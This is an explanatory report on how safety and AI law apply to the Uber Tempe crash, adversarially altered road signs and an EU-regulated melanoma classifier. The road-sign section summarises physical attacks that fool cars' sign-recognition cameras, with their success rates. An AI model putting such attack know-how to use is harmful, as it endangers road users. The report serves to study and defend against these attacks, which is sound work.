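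Two planned technical reports could help more immediately. DIN, the German standards body, lists 2 June 2026 as the starting date for both *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The report on metrics would be a good place to explain how to derive a limit on detector errors from a limit on accidents, though DIN's entry gives no details of its contents.

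## The 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that the ride-hailing company Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber had installed its own experimental driving system in the car, a Volvo XC90, and that system was driving while an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

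The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system reported no sensor or system failures, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. Unless design errors count as faults, the crash involved no fault for ISO 26262 to address.

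### The last six seconds

The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
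| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | One-second suppression of braking begins |
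| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert sounds; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Vasquez takes the wheel |

(The car lost some speed before the alert because it was approaching a planned right turn.)

The system predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a typical goal for that kind of object, such as following the lane. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the previous positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the system treated her as a new object with no history of movement each time it reclassified her. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even for pedestrians it had no built-in goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could infer such a goal only by tracking the person consistently.

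The classifier was probably a learned component, but the rule for discarding an object's earlier positions was an ordinary design decision. After the crash, Uber changed the rule so that the system keeps an object's history when its label changes. Under the new rule, the same run of wrong labels might have done much less harm. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the problem with the old rule.

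Uber had also restricted emergency braking. If avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 m/s², or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 m/s³, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. The operator could take over during that second, but the system did not alert her. It then braked up to those limits if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

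The delay has drawn the most attention, but the limit on how quickly braking could build up also mattered. At 5 m/s³, a car needs 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. Even without the delay, braking within Uber's limits would have slowed the car by only about 8 mph. The car could brake harder, at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) according to the Tempe police. At that rate it would stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres, and Herzberg was about 22 metres away, based on the speeds in the NTSB timeline. Immediate full braking might just have avoided hitting her, and would very likely have made any impact much less severe.

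Uber imposed the restrictions to prevent false alarms from causing needless extreme manoeuvres. This was a real concern, like the unintended braking in the ISO 21448 example. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car, although the NTSB does not link them to false alarms. Uber later dropped the delay, raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³ and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so that result is weak evidence for how the system would perform on a road with a 45 mph limit.

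### Two companies' brakes in one car

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. The brake worked when a person drove the car and was disabled when Uber's system drove it. Volvo had made this arrangement possible, and both companies considered the two systems incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

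Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its emergency brake avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the pedestrian function's 43 mph limit, so the result may overstate how well the brake would have worked. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, physically tested the same model at the same speed, using a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's brake would probably have saved Herzberg or at least reduced the force of the impact.

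Volvo's emergency brake worked in the mode Volvo had designed it for, and Uber's system followed its own design, but combining them created a hazard. Uber had replaced Volvo's brake with a system that was in some respects worse at emergency braking, and relied on the operator to compensate. By December 2018, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority, so both could stay on.

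### The human monitor

Vasquez was the last safeguard. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving a bend in the road. That estimate seems cautious, because the car left the bend 243 feet from the point of impact and needed about 70 feet to stop, which leaves about 2.7 seconds to begin braking.

But Vasquez had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, and she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, so an alert at the start of the braking delay would probably also have come too late.

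Records show that the backup driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports her lawyers' account that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. If that is true, she was still not watching the road, but Uber would bear more responsibility for her distraction.

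People are poor at watching for rare failures, and they get worse as the failures become rarer. Psychologists call this automation complacency. Improving a driving system can therefore weaken the human backup. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

Uber had reason to expect inattention from its operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules, then retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, it went from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more test cars.

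### Which rules applied

The table sets out which approach would have addressed each factor, and what was in force on the day of the crash.

| Factor | Approach that would address it | Standard or law in March 2018 | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction (none found) | ISO 26262 | ISO 26262, voluntary | Uber and Volvo |
| Changing labels, lost history, no allowance for jaywalking | ISO 21448 | None | Uber |
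| Delayed and limited braking | ISO 21448 | None | Uber |
| Disabled Volvo brake | Joint hazard analysis by both companies | None that clearly applied | Uber, with Volvo's cooperation |
| Inattentive operator | Analysis of foreseeable misuse; rules for test operators | Voluntary SAE guidelines; Arizona's ban on watching video while driving | Vasquez and Uber |
| No safety plan or dedicated safety manager | Safety management system | None | Uber |

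The forerunner of ISO 21448 was published in 2019, after the crash. The customer-supplier rules in ISO 26262 apply to production vehicles, but Uber's system was a prototype inside a modified production car. The closest match was a set of voluntary SAE guidelines from 2015 for testing automated cars on public roads, which covered operator training and oversight.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards for new vehicles. None of them covered automated driving or emergency braking systems, so switching off Volvo's emergency braking system did not break any. NHTSA had published guidance on 12 safety topics and invited developers to submit self-assessments, but they could decline, and NHTSA did not evaluate the reports it received.

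An Arizona executive order, signed 17 days before the crash, required a written statement from companies that tested cars with nobody inside. Uber's car had an operator inside, so the company did not have to submit anything.

The law prohibited Vasquez from watching video at the wheel, but it did not require Uber to analyse what would happen if she did, or any of the other factors in the last five rows.

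### Whom the investigators and courts held responsible

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed include Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. They also include Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department. The NTSB did not list NHTSA as a contributing factor, although it found the agency's self-assessment process inadequate and addressed two of its six recommendations to the agency. It made no recommendations to Volvo.

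These conclusions have no direct legal force. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages.

The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so the attorney of another Arizona county, Sheila Polk (2019), reviewed the evidence. She found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, without giving reasons, and returned the case. Prosecutors then charged Vasquez, the operator, with negligent homicide. LAist reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash on undisclosed terms, according to Vanian's *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (2018), so no court ruled on the company's liability in that claim.

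Uber wholly or partly controlled every factor in the table, while Vasquez controlled one. Her conviction can still be justified, because criminal liability depends on how a person carried out her own duty, and she had been looking away from the road for a third of the drive. But the outcome of her case is a poor guide to how the crash could have been prevented. A more attentive operator or better path prediction would probably have prevented it, and Volvo's brake might have.

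### One company's safety culture, or missing rules?

The crash could be blamed mainly on Uber's carelessness rather than on the standards. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* emphasizes this carelessness in its title, and the NTSB attributes Uber's contributing failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

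The best evidence for this view is that Uber knew about jaywalkers. It trained its operators with motorised dummies that moved into the road, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians during tests. Yet the software made no allowance for them. Uber would have learned nothing new from a standard that required it to look for such situations. It also corrected most of the problems within nine months, without any new federal standard. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

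The website Visual Expert objects that the NTSB left the driving system out of its formal list of contributing factors, although the NTSB discusses the system's limitations at length in its findings. The car was within its operational design domain, since it was on a mapped route, in permitted weather and below Uber's speed limit. Visual Expert argues instead that the car was outside the domain and that the software failed to recognise this. Uber had included a street where people jaywalk in the domain, but its software could not reliably predict what jaywalkers would do.

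Safety culture explains Uber's choices well, but it is a weak defence of the rules, because voluntary rules work best for companies that are already careful. By late 2019, 16 developers had sent NHTSA a self-assessment, while California had issued testing permits to 62. Pennsylvania introduced a voluntary permit after the crash and asked all six applicants for more information or clarification before approving them, so Uber was not the only company whose first account of its testing was incomplete or unclear.

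For tests above 25 mph, Pennsylvania's guidance calls for a second operator or evidence of enhanced training for a single one. Uber was testing in Tempe at up to 45 mph with one operator. A reviewer applying Pennsylvania's criteria would at least have asked how Uber kept that operator attentive.

### US duties by late 2026

The NTSB wanted NHTSA to require self-assessments from companies that test on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. It wanted Arizona to require companies to submit an application that included a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application. When the NTSB reported in November 2019, Arizona had not changed its requirements, and another company could still test there as Uber had.

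Federal duties changed in one important way in June 2021, when NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. These reports can reveal patterns, but the order doesn't require companies to analyse hazards before anyone gets hurt.

NHTSA is now working on performance requirements as well. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated cars, with tests to measure them, and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. The first step is only a request for comments. The plan follows several incidents, which show that functional insufficiencies are not limited to Uber. In one, Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed.

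Meanwhile, NHTSA wants to remove requirements that assume a human driver. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the mandatory brake pedal for vehicles that people will never drive, while keeping the braking performance requirements. It has also sought comments on a wider framework for automated vehicles. NACTO, an association of city transport officials, responded in September with *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026). In October, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) described a federal plan to move automated vehicles from limited to broader use. None of these proposals and plans yet requires a developer to do a new safety analysis.

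States are still filling the gaps themselves. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that driverless trucks are meeting public wariness and even litigation as they move from testing to deployment.

A federal test with a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a dark road could well have exposed the flaw in Uber's path prediction. But the test would have helped Herzberg only if it had applied to prototypes with a supervisor on board. Uber's Volvo met every federal standard for new cars, and it still met them after Uber added an experimental driving system.

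## An altered road sign: safety rules and security rules

Suppose that, unlike in Tempe, someone tries to deceive the car. A stranger puts stickers on a speed limit sign so that people can still read it but a car's camera misreads it. The stranger never touches the car, and its chips, wiring and software all work as built. The sign is an adversarial example, an input designed to make a learned component go wrong. If a carmaker has separate safety and security teams, each can find a reason in its own standards to treat the sign as the other's responsibility.

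### Tests on production cars

Researchers have been making such signs since at least 2017, at first to mislead neural networks in research settings. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system. Altered speed limit signs consistently misled a car's sign recognition in real driving, and the team did not need to know how the system worked internally. The team also designed the changes to be less noticeable to people.

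Results from one car are a poor guide to how others will behave. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the US. They used three published methods of hiding stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from a camera, and drove past the signs at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in sunshine. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker design, three times each. The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two, both of which involved the same car and the stop sign. The attacks succeeded in 6.67% of tests overall, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers.

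The risk is higher than the low average for owners of that one car, which missed the stop sign with two of the six sticker designs. Three runs are also too few to show that the other cars are unaffected by the stickers, because a sticker that works half the time would still fail in all three runs one time in eight.

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. The sign stayed in memory even when the testers showed it for one second, took it away and waited a minute. Stickers can hide a sign from such a car only if they prevent detection at every moment when the camera could detect it. If there are *n* such moments, and the stickers work with probability *p* at each one independently, they hide the sign with probability *pⁿ*. With ten moments and a 90% chance at each, that is about 35%.

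The same memory makes it easier to plant a false sign, because the camera only has to be wrong once. If the camera has an independent chance *p* of being fooled at each of *n* moments, the false sign gets into the car's memory with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 10% chance at each of ten moments, that is about 65%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory may be a major reason why so few attacks worked. Their results support this only in part, because the one car without a memory resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop sign has a memory. Other differences between the cars must matter too.

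The tests measured whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, and an attentive driver can stop at a stop sign the car missed. The danger is greater if the car sets its own speed from the signs it reads, and greater still if nobody is supervising it.

### One sign, five sets of rules

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and misreading an altered road sign is not usually considered one. According to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022), the 2018 edition covers cybersecurity only at its interface with functional safety. A team could still call the misreading a malfunction, but ISO 26262 would be of little help. Werling and colleagues could not work out how to validate a safety concept under the standard even when a sensor is merely noisy.

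ISO 21448 looks more promising because it covers functional insufficiencies. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) divides these into incomplete requirements and technical limitations, and the altered sign may expose both. Perhaps nobody required the network to withstand stickers, and the network relies on visual details that people ignore. An insufficiency leads to harm when a triggering condition, something in the car's situation, sets off hazardous behaviour. Stickers on a sign seem to be such a condition. But the standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so a safety team that regards the stickers as an attack can leave them out of its analysis.

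An altered road sign doesn't fit well under foreseeable misuse. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes misuse in the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 as something drivers do when they interact with the car. The stranger who altered the sign isn't using the car, and the driver is using it as intended.

Some researchers do analyse attacks under ISO 21448. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) treats an attack on a sensor as a performance limitation and examines which parts of the system would fail and which would stay safe. This seems the better approach, because the weakness is in the car no matter who exploits it. However, a safety team that left the altered sign out of its analysis could cite the standard's exclusion.

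The security team works with ISO/SAE 21434, which sets out a process and minimum criteria for cybersecurity engineering throughout a vehicle's life. Its central method is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Engineers list the assets that need protection, describe how an attacker could compromise each one, rate the impact and feasibility of the attack, and decide what to do about it. The standard doesn't cover specific attacks, so the altered sign belongs in the analysis if the list of assets includes the integrity of sensor data, but not if it includes only control units, data links and encryption keys. The method can accommodate altered signs. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) cites a 2023 threat analysis by Ghosh and colleagues that included them.

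Unlike these standards, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is binding in the countries that apply it. It makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official clearance for a vehicle model. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, notes that the regulation's requirements map closely to those of ISO/SAE 21434.

The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". It is debatable whether a sign that fools a camera threatens the camera. But the regulation also requires an "exhaustive" risk assessment that covers every threat in its Annex 5 and "any other relevant risk". An altered sign is surely a relevant risk for a car that reads signs.

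Annex 5 doesn't mention road signs, but it lists two similar threats, interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. Its example of the second is a magnet that tampers with a gearbox sensor. Like an altered sign, the magnet can falsify what the electronics measure while leaving them intact. For the magnet, the annex calls for measures against unauthorised access, which are less suited to a road sign because anyone can walk up to one. Comparing data from different sources, which the annex suggests for falsified driving data, would be more useful. A car that checked its camera against a map could detect that a 30 limit had become an 80. If the listed countermeasures don't fit a risk, the manufacturer must find another that does.

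Regulation 155 is best read as covering the altered sign, but if a manufacturer left the sign out of its risk assessment, the omission could easily go unnoticed. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored a threat listed in the annex, but an unlisted threat is considered only if somebody thinks of it. The authority also focuses its tests on risks that the manufacturer's own assessment rated high.

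| Standard or regulation | Reason to include the sign | Reason to leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A wrong output might count as a malfunction | Nothing is broken |
| ISO 21448 | The network's weakness is a functional insufficiency | Cybersecurity threats are excluded |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | An attacker corrupts what the camera reports | The list of assets may stop at the car's electronics and data links |
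| UN Regulation 155 | "Any other relevant risk" | No road signs in the annex, and nobody tampers with a component |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | It addresses the robustness of AI components | It takes over only once engineers expect to give the AI component safety requirements |

Each team can therefore reasonably leave the hazard to the other. The safety team records the altered sign as an attack and leaves it to the security team. The security team sees that nobody gains access to the vehicle and records the sign as a perception problem, which is the safety team's job. Each team has followed its own standard, but the engineers who train the network never receive a requirement about altered signs.

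### Mud instead of stickers

Mud, rust or a dent could make the camera misread the same sign in the same way, and ISO 21448 clearly covers that case. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) gives misclassification by an object detector as its example of what the standard's predecessor addresses. The safety team therefore has to assess dirty or damaged signs.

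The two cases differ in whether someone meant to fool the car, which the car can't detect. A football fan who puts a club sticker on the sign acts deliberately but doesn't mean to fool a car. ISO 21448 presumably covers this case, even though a malicious stranger could have used the same sticker. After a crash, the car's data may show only that it read 80 instead of 30, so neither the safety team nor the security team can tell whose case it is until someone inspects the sign.

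Intention matters for estimating the risk. Mud lands on signs regardless of how it affects cameras, so a manufacturer can estimate from test drives how often it causes errors. An attacker can choose the sign outside a school and reuse a design that works against every car of the same model, so past driving data are a poor guide to how often attacks will happen. A good result with dirty signs therefore can't replace a test with altered ones. But both tests concern the same component and may lead to the same remedy, such as checking the camera's reading against the map.

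### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, makes a similar division. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 requires them to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities, with measures to address adversarial examples "where appropriate".

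The muddy sign would come under paragraph 4 and the altered sign under paragraph 5. The difference matters in practice because another law provides a shortcut only for the cybersecurity requirements.

That law is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets cybersecurity requirements for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI system within its scope counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if three conditions hold:

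- the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's own essential requirements;
- the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet them too;
- the declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates the level of cybersecurity protection that Article 15 requires.

The third condition limits how much work this saves. A manufacturer can't rely on secure updates and strong passwords alone if Article 15 also requires protection against adversarial examples. It can still put the evidence in one declaration, and the AI Act's assessment procedure usually covers both sets of cybersecurity requirements. The rule doesn't apply in reverse, so compliance with the AI Act doesn't count as compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU repeated the rule in Article 42(3) of the AI Act to make it more visible, without changing its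 effect.

The shortcut does not cover accuracy or robustness. Suppose the lift with the learned door detector is connected to a network. If the detector can still recognise passengers when a prankster uses a patterned poster designed to hide them, that helps to show cybersecurity. The lift company must show separately that the detector works with a greasy lens.

| Product with high-risk AI | Does Article 15 apply directly? | Does the Cyber Resilience Act apply? | Can the manufacturer use the shortcut? |
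|---|---|---|---|
| Connected lift | Yes, from August 2028 | Yes | Yes |
| Medical device | Yes, from August 2028 | No, medical device law has its own cybersecurity rules | No |
| Connected industrial robot | No, equivalent requirements are to come through machinery law | Yes | No, there is no direct Article 15 duty to satisfy |
| Car | No, requirements are to come through vehicle law | No, vehicle law has its own cybersecurity rules | No |

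The shortcut doesn't cover cars under either law. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the EU's vehicle safety regulation because, according to the Act's preamble, that regulation already imposes cybersecurity requirements in line with UN Regulation 155. The AI Act, which names adversarial examples, applies to cars almost only through vehicle law. For now, the binding cybersecurity rules for a car that reads road signs therefore don't mention adversarial examples.

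### Analysing safety and security together

Pavlitska and colleagues propose combining the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 with the threat analysis from ISO/SAE 21434. Engineers define the system once, identify both hazards and threats, rate each by its own method, and then compare the resulting safety and security goals. They tried this on camera perception for cars at Level 3 and above.

Their safety and security analyses both covered crafted inputs. For safety, they gave misclassification of such inputs the worst controllability rating, C3, because at Level 4 and above no driver is available to step in. For security, they gave a high risk rating to a sticker that makes the network classify a vehicle as empty road. Other weaknesses ranked differently in the two analyses. For example, they judged implausible outputs, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air, less serious for safety than for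 security, where an attacker might cause them deliberately. The ratings are based on the team's judgement rather than incident data, so they are more useful for illustrating the method than for estimating the size of the risks.

The cars' memory for signs gives a stronger reason for joint analysis. It protects against stickers that hide a sign and helps when a lorry blocks the camera's view. But it also lets a brief error persist until the car has passed the spot, whether the cause was a planted sign or a reflection. A team that looked only at missed signs would therefore want a longer memory than one that looked only at false signs, so somebody has to weigh the two errors against each other.

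Joint analysis takes time. Carmakers already have to keep their ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 documents consistent, and adding ISO/SAE 21434 gives them three pairs of standards to reconcile instead of one. The ratings are also hard to convert. Exposure in ISO 26262 describes how often a situation occurs, whereas feasibility in a threat analysis describes how hard an attack is, which can change as soon as someone publishes a new method. Secrecy also hinders joint analysis. Wang and colleagues agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal exactly which cars they had tested, which makes it harder for attackers to pick a target but also deprives safety engineers elsewhere of useful information.

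Altered signs deserve some effort even though anyone who wants to cause a crash can steal a stop sign. People notice a missing sign and the road authority can replace it, but an altered sign that looks normal to people may mislead cars for months. The ease of theft is still a fair reason to limit spending on protection against altered signs.

A full joint analysis may not be necessary for every function. An option that takes less work is to list the possible causes of the error "the car misreads a speed limit", from snow and mud to stickers and counterfeit signs, and give each cause a named owner before deciding which standard applies. Approval authorities could ask to see such a list. Regulation 155 requires them to employ people with cybersecurity skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment, and a footnote gives ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and the forerunner of ISO 21448 as examples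 of relevant knowledge.

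## An AI diagnostic device under EU medical device law and the AI Act

Medical devices, unlike cars, are in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so their manufacturers have to satisfy both the Act and the law on medical devices.

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that examines photographs of skin and flags possible melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The company trained the program on labelled photographs, and a dermatologist sees its result next to each patient's photograph. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) already covers this program, and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will apply to it from 2 August 2028.

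The main official guidance on how the two laws fit together is MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers from June 2025. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), which has representatives from all EU countries, endorsed it jointly with the AI Board, its counterpart for the AI Act. The answers aren't binding, and the 2026 amendment to the AI Act has made several of them out of date. However, *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), an explainer by the consultancy OpenRegulatory, still listed the document as current in August 2026.

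The MDCG regards the two laws as complementary. The MDR covers the risks of medical software in general, and the AI Act adds requirements for risks specific to AI, which the MDR doesn't explicitly address. For the melanoma program, the two laws compare as follows.

| Matter | Duplicated | Added by the AI Act | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A continuous process to find and reduce risks to health and safety | Risks to fundamental rights | Control over how a hospital reorganises its work around the program |
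| Data | Data must represent the intended patients | Rules for training data and checks for bias | A limit on how far accuracy may differ between groups |
| Clinical evidence | Tests that the program works as intended | Test metrics and thresholds fixed in advance | From the AI Act: evidence that patients benefit |
| Human oversight | Design and training that reduce user errors | A design that lets people understand the program's limits and intervene | Enough time for the doctor to check each verdict |
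| Changes after sale | A new assessment after major changes | Advance assessment of planned changes | A shared test of what counts as major |
| Incidents | Very little, because the Act leaves harm to health to device law | Reports of breaches of fundamental rights law | Reports of serious damage to property |

### Which diagnostic programs are high-risk

The MDR sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of rising risk. A program is high-risk under the AI Act if device law requires it to be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation designated to check products. That includes every program in Class IIa or above, and the MDCG says most AI devices belong in those classes. The melanoma program would almost certainly be in Class IIa or above. High-risk status under the AI Act does not, in turn, move a device into a higher medical class.

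Under certain conditions, the MDR lets a hospital make the same program for use on its own patients without involving a notified body, and the program is then not high-risk under the AI Act. A hospital may know its own patients and cameras better than an outside company, but it usually has fewer photographs to train on and fewer engineers to notice a mistake. The MDCG acknowledges the risks of these in-house programs and promises further guidance.

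A version for patients' phones has another gap. The AI Act places duties on deployers, a term that excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The MDCG warns against equating deployers with the MDR's "users", who include lay people. Somebody who photographs a mole at home is therefore a user under the MDR but not a deployer under the Act. A hospital would have to monitor the program and alert the manufacturer to problems, but nobody has that duty when a patient uses it at home.

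The date when the Act's duties begin can also be unclear. A program that sorts emergency patients by urgency can be a medical device and also appear in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The MDCG thought only the product route should count in such cases. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU confirmed that such a program follows device law's assessment procedure, but didn't say which starting date applies. The duties for Annex III uses begin on 2 December 2027, eight months before those for products, so a cautious manufacturer would prepare for the earlier date.

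### Risk management

Both laws require the company to look for risks, reduce them and keep reviewing them for as long as the program is in use. They also put the measures in much the same order. The company should design a risk out if it can, add protective measures against whatever remains, and then inform and train the people who use the program. For the AI Act, this order is in paragraph 5 of the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, and for medical devices, the MDCG describes it. The company can therefore use one analysis of health risks for both laws.

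The AI Act also requires the manufacturer to assess risks to fundamental rights. If a hospital gives early appointments to patients whom the program flags, groups of people whose melanomas it often misses will wait longer. The manufacturer would record the delay in treatment in a safety analysis, but under the Act it would also have to consider who is waiting and whether the difference amounts to discrimination.

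The two laws describe acceptable risk differently. Under device law, the company weighs the remaining risk against the benefit. A program that misses one melanoma in ten may be acceptable if dermatologists find more cancers with it than without it. Article 9 of the AI Act also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but it doesn't mention benefit. Assessors will probably accept the same reasoning for both laws, since the Act takes a system's intended purpose into account.

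Article 9 of the AI Act covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a hospital uses the program as a reason to halve its dermatology staff, the company can do little more than warn against the cut.

### Training data and clinical evidence

The MDR focuses on evidence that the device works, so the company must evaluate the program with robust clinical data that represent its intended use. The AI Act also regulates the program's training, validation and testing data, which must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A wrongly labelled training photograph would matter under device law mainly if it affected the program's results, but it is a shortcoming under the AI Act even if it has no effect on them.

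The AI Act and device law use the word "validation" differently, which can mislead. In the AI Act, engineers use validation data to evaluate and tune a system during development, and testing data to check it independently at the end. In device law, clinical validation shows that the device is safe and gives accurate, clinically relevant results. If the company presented results on its AI Act validation data as clinical validation, it would be testing the program on photographs used to tune it, and the program would look better than it is.

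The AI Act has no counterpart to the MDR's clinical evaluation. It requires accuracy, robustness, and testing against metrics and thresholds that the company has set beforehand. A program could meet these requirements by reliably flagging melanomas that any dermatologist would have spotted, but the company might then struggle to show a clinical benefit under the MDR. The older law is stricter in this respect, and a company that relied on the AI Act alone would leave out evidence that its device helps patients.

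Clinical studies of AI devices may come under both laws. The MDCG considers a clinical investigation of a high-risk AI device to be real-world testing under the AI Act. When it took this position, the Act's main rules on such testing covered only Annex III uses. The 2026 amendment extended them to products in Section A of Annex I, "without prejudice" to other law on such tests. It isn't clear whether a company with an approved clinical study must now also draw up a testing plan under the AI Act.

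### Where unequal accuracy comes to light

Suppose the company tests the program on 200 photographs of melanoma, and the program detects melanoma in 167 of the 180 from patients with light skin and 13 of the 20 from patients with dark skin.

| Patients | Melanomas | Found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 180 | 167 | 93% |
| Dark skin | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 90% |

The overall 90% figure does not show this difference. The 65% figure is also very uncertain, because it comes from only 20 cases and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 85%. The program might be only somewhat worse on dark skin, or it might miss more than half of the melanomas. The company would need about 90 such photographs to estimate the figure to within ten percentage points.

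The company could discover this problem at several points. Article 10 of the AI Act requires it to examine its data for biases that could affect health, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against any it finds. This examination should make the scarcity of photographs of dark skin obvious. If the company misses it, it could still find the problem during the clinical evaluation. The MDCG expects samples large enough to represent patients of different ages, sexes, ethnicities and places, and expects manufacturers to identify groups for whom the model may underperform. Article 9 also requires the company to consider whether the program is likely to adversely affect under-18s or other vulnerable groups.

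The new Article 4a of the AI Act lets the company process sensitive data, such as patients' ethnic origin, to check for bias if it can't do the check with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must keep the sensitive data secure, not pass them to others, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This permission is already in force, so companies can use it before the Article 10 duties begin. The deletion rule may cause trouble when a company retrains its program and wants to repeat the check on the same patients.

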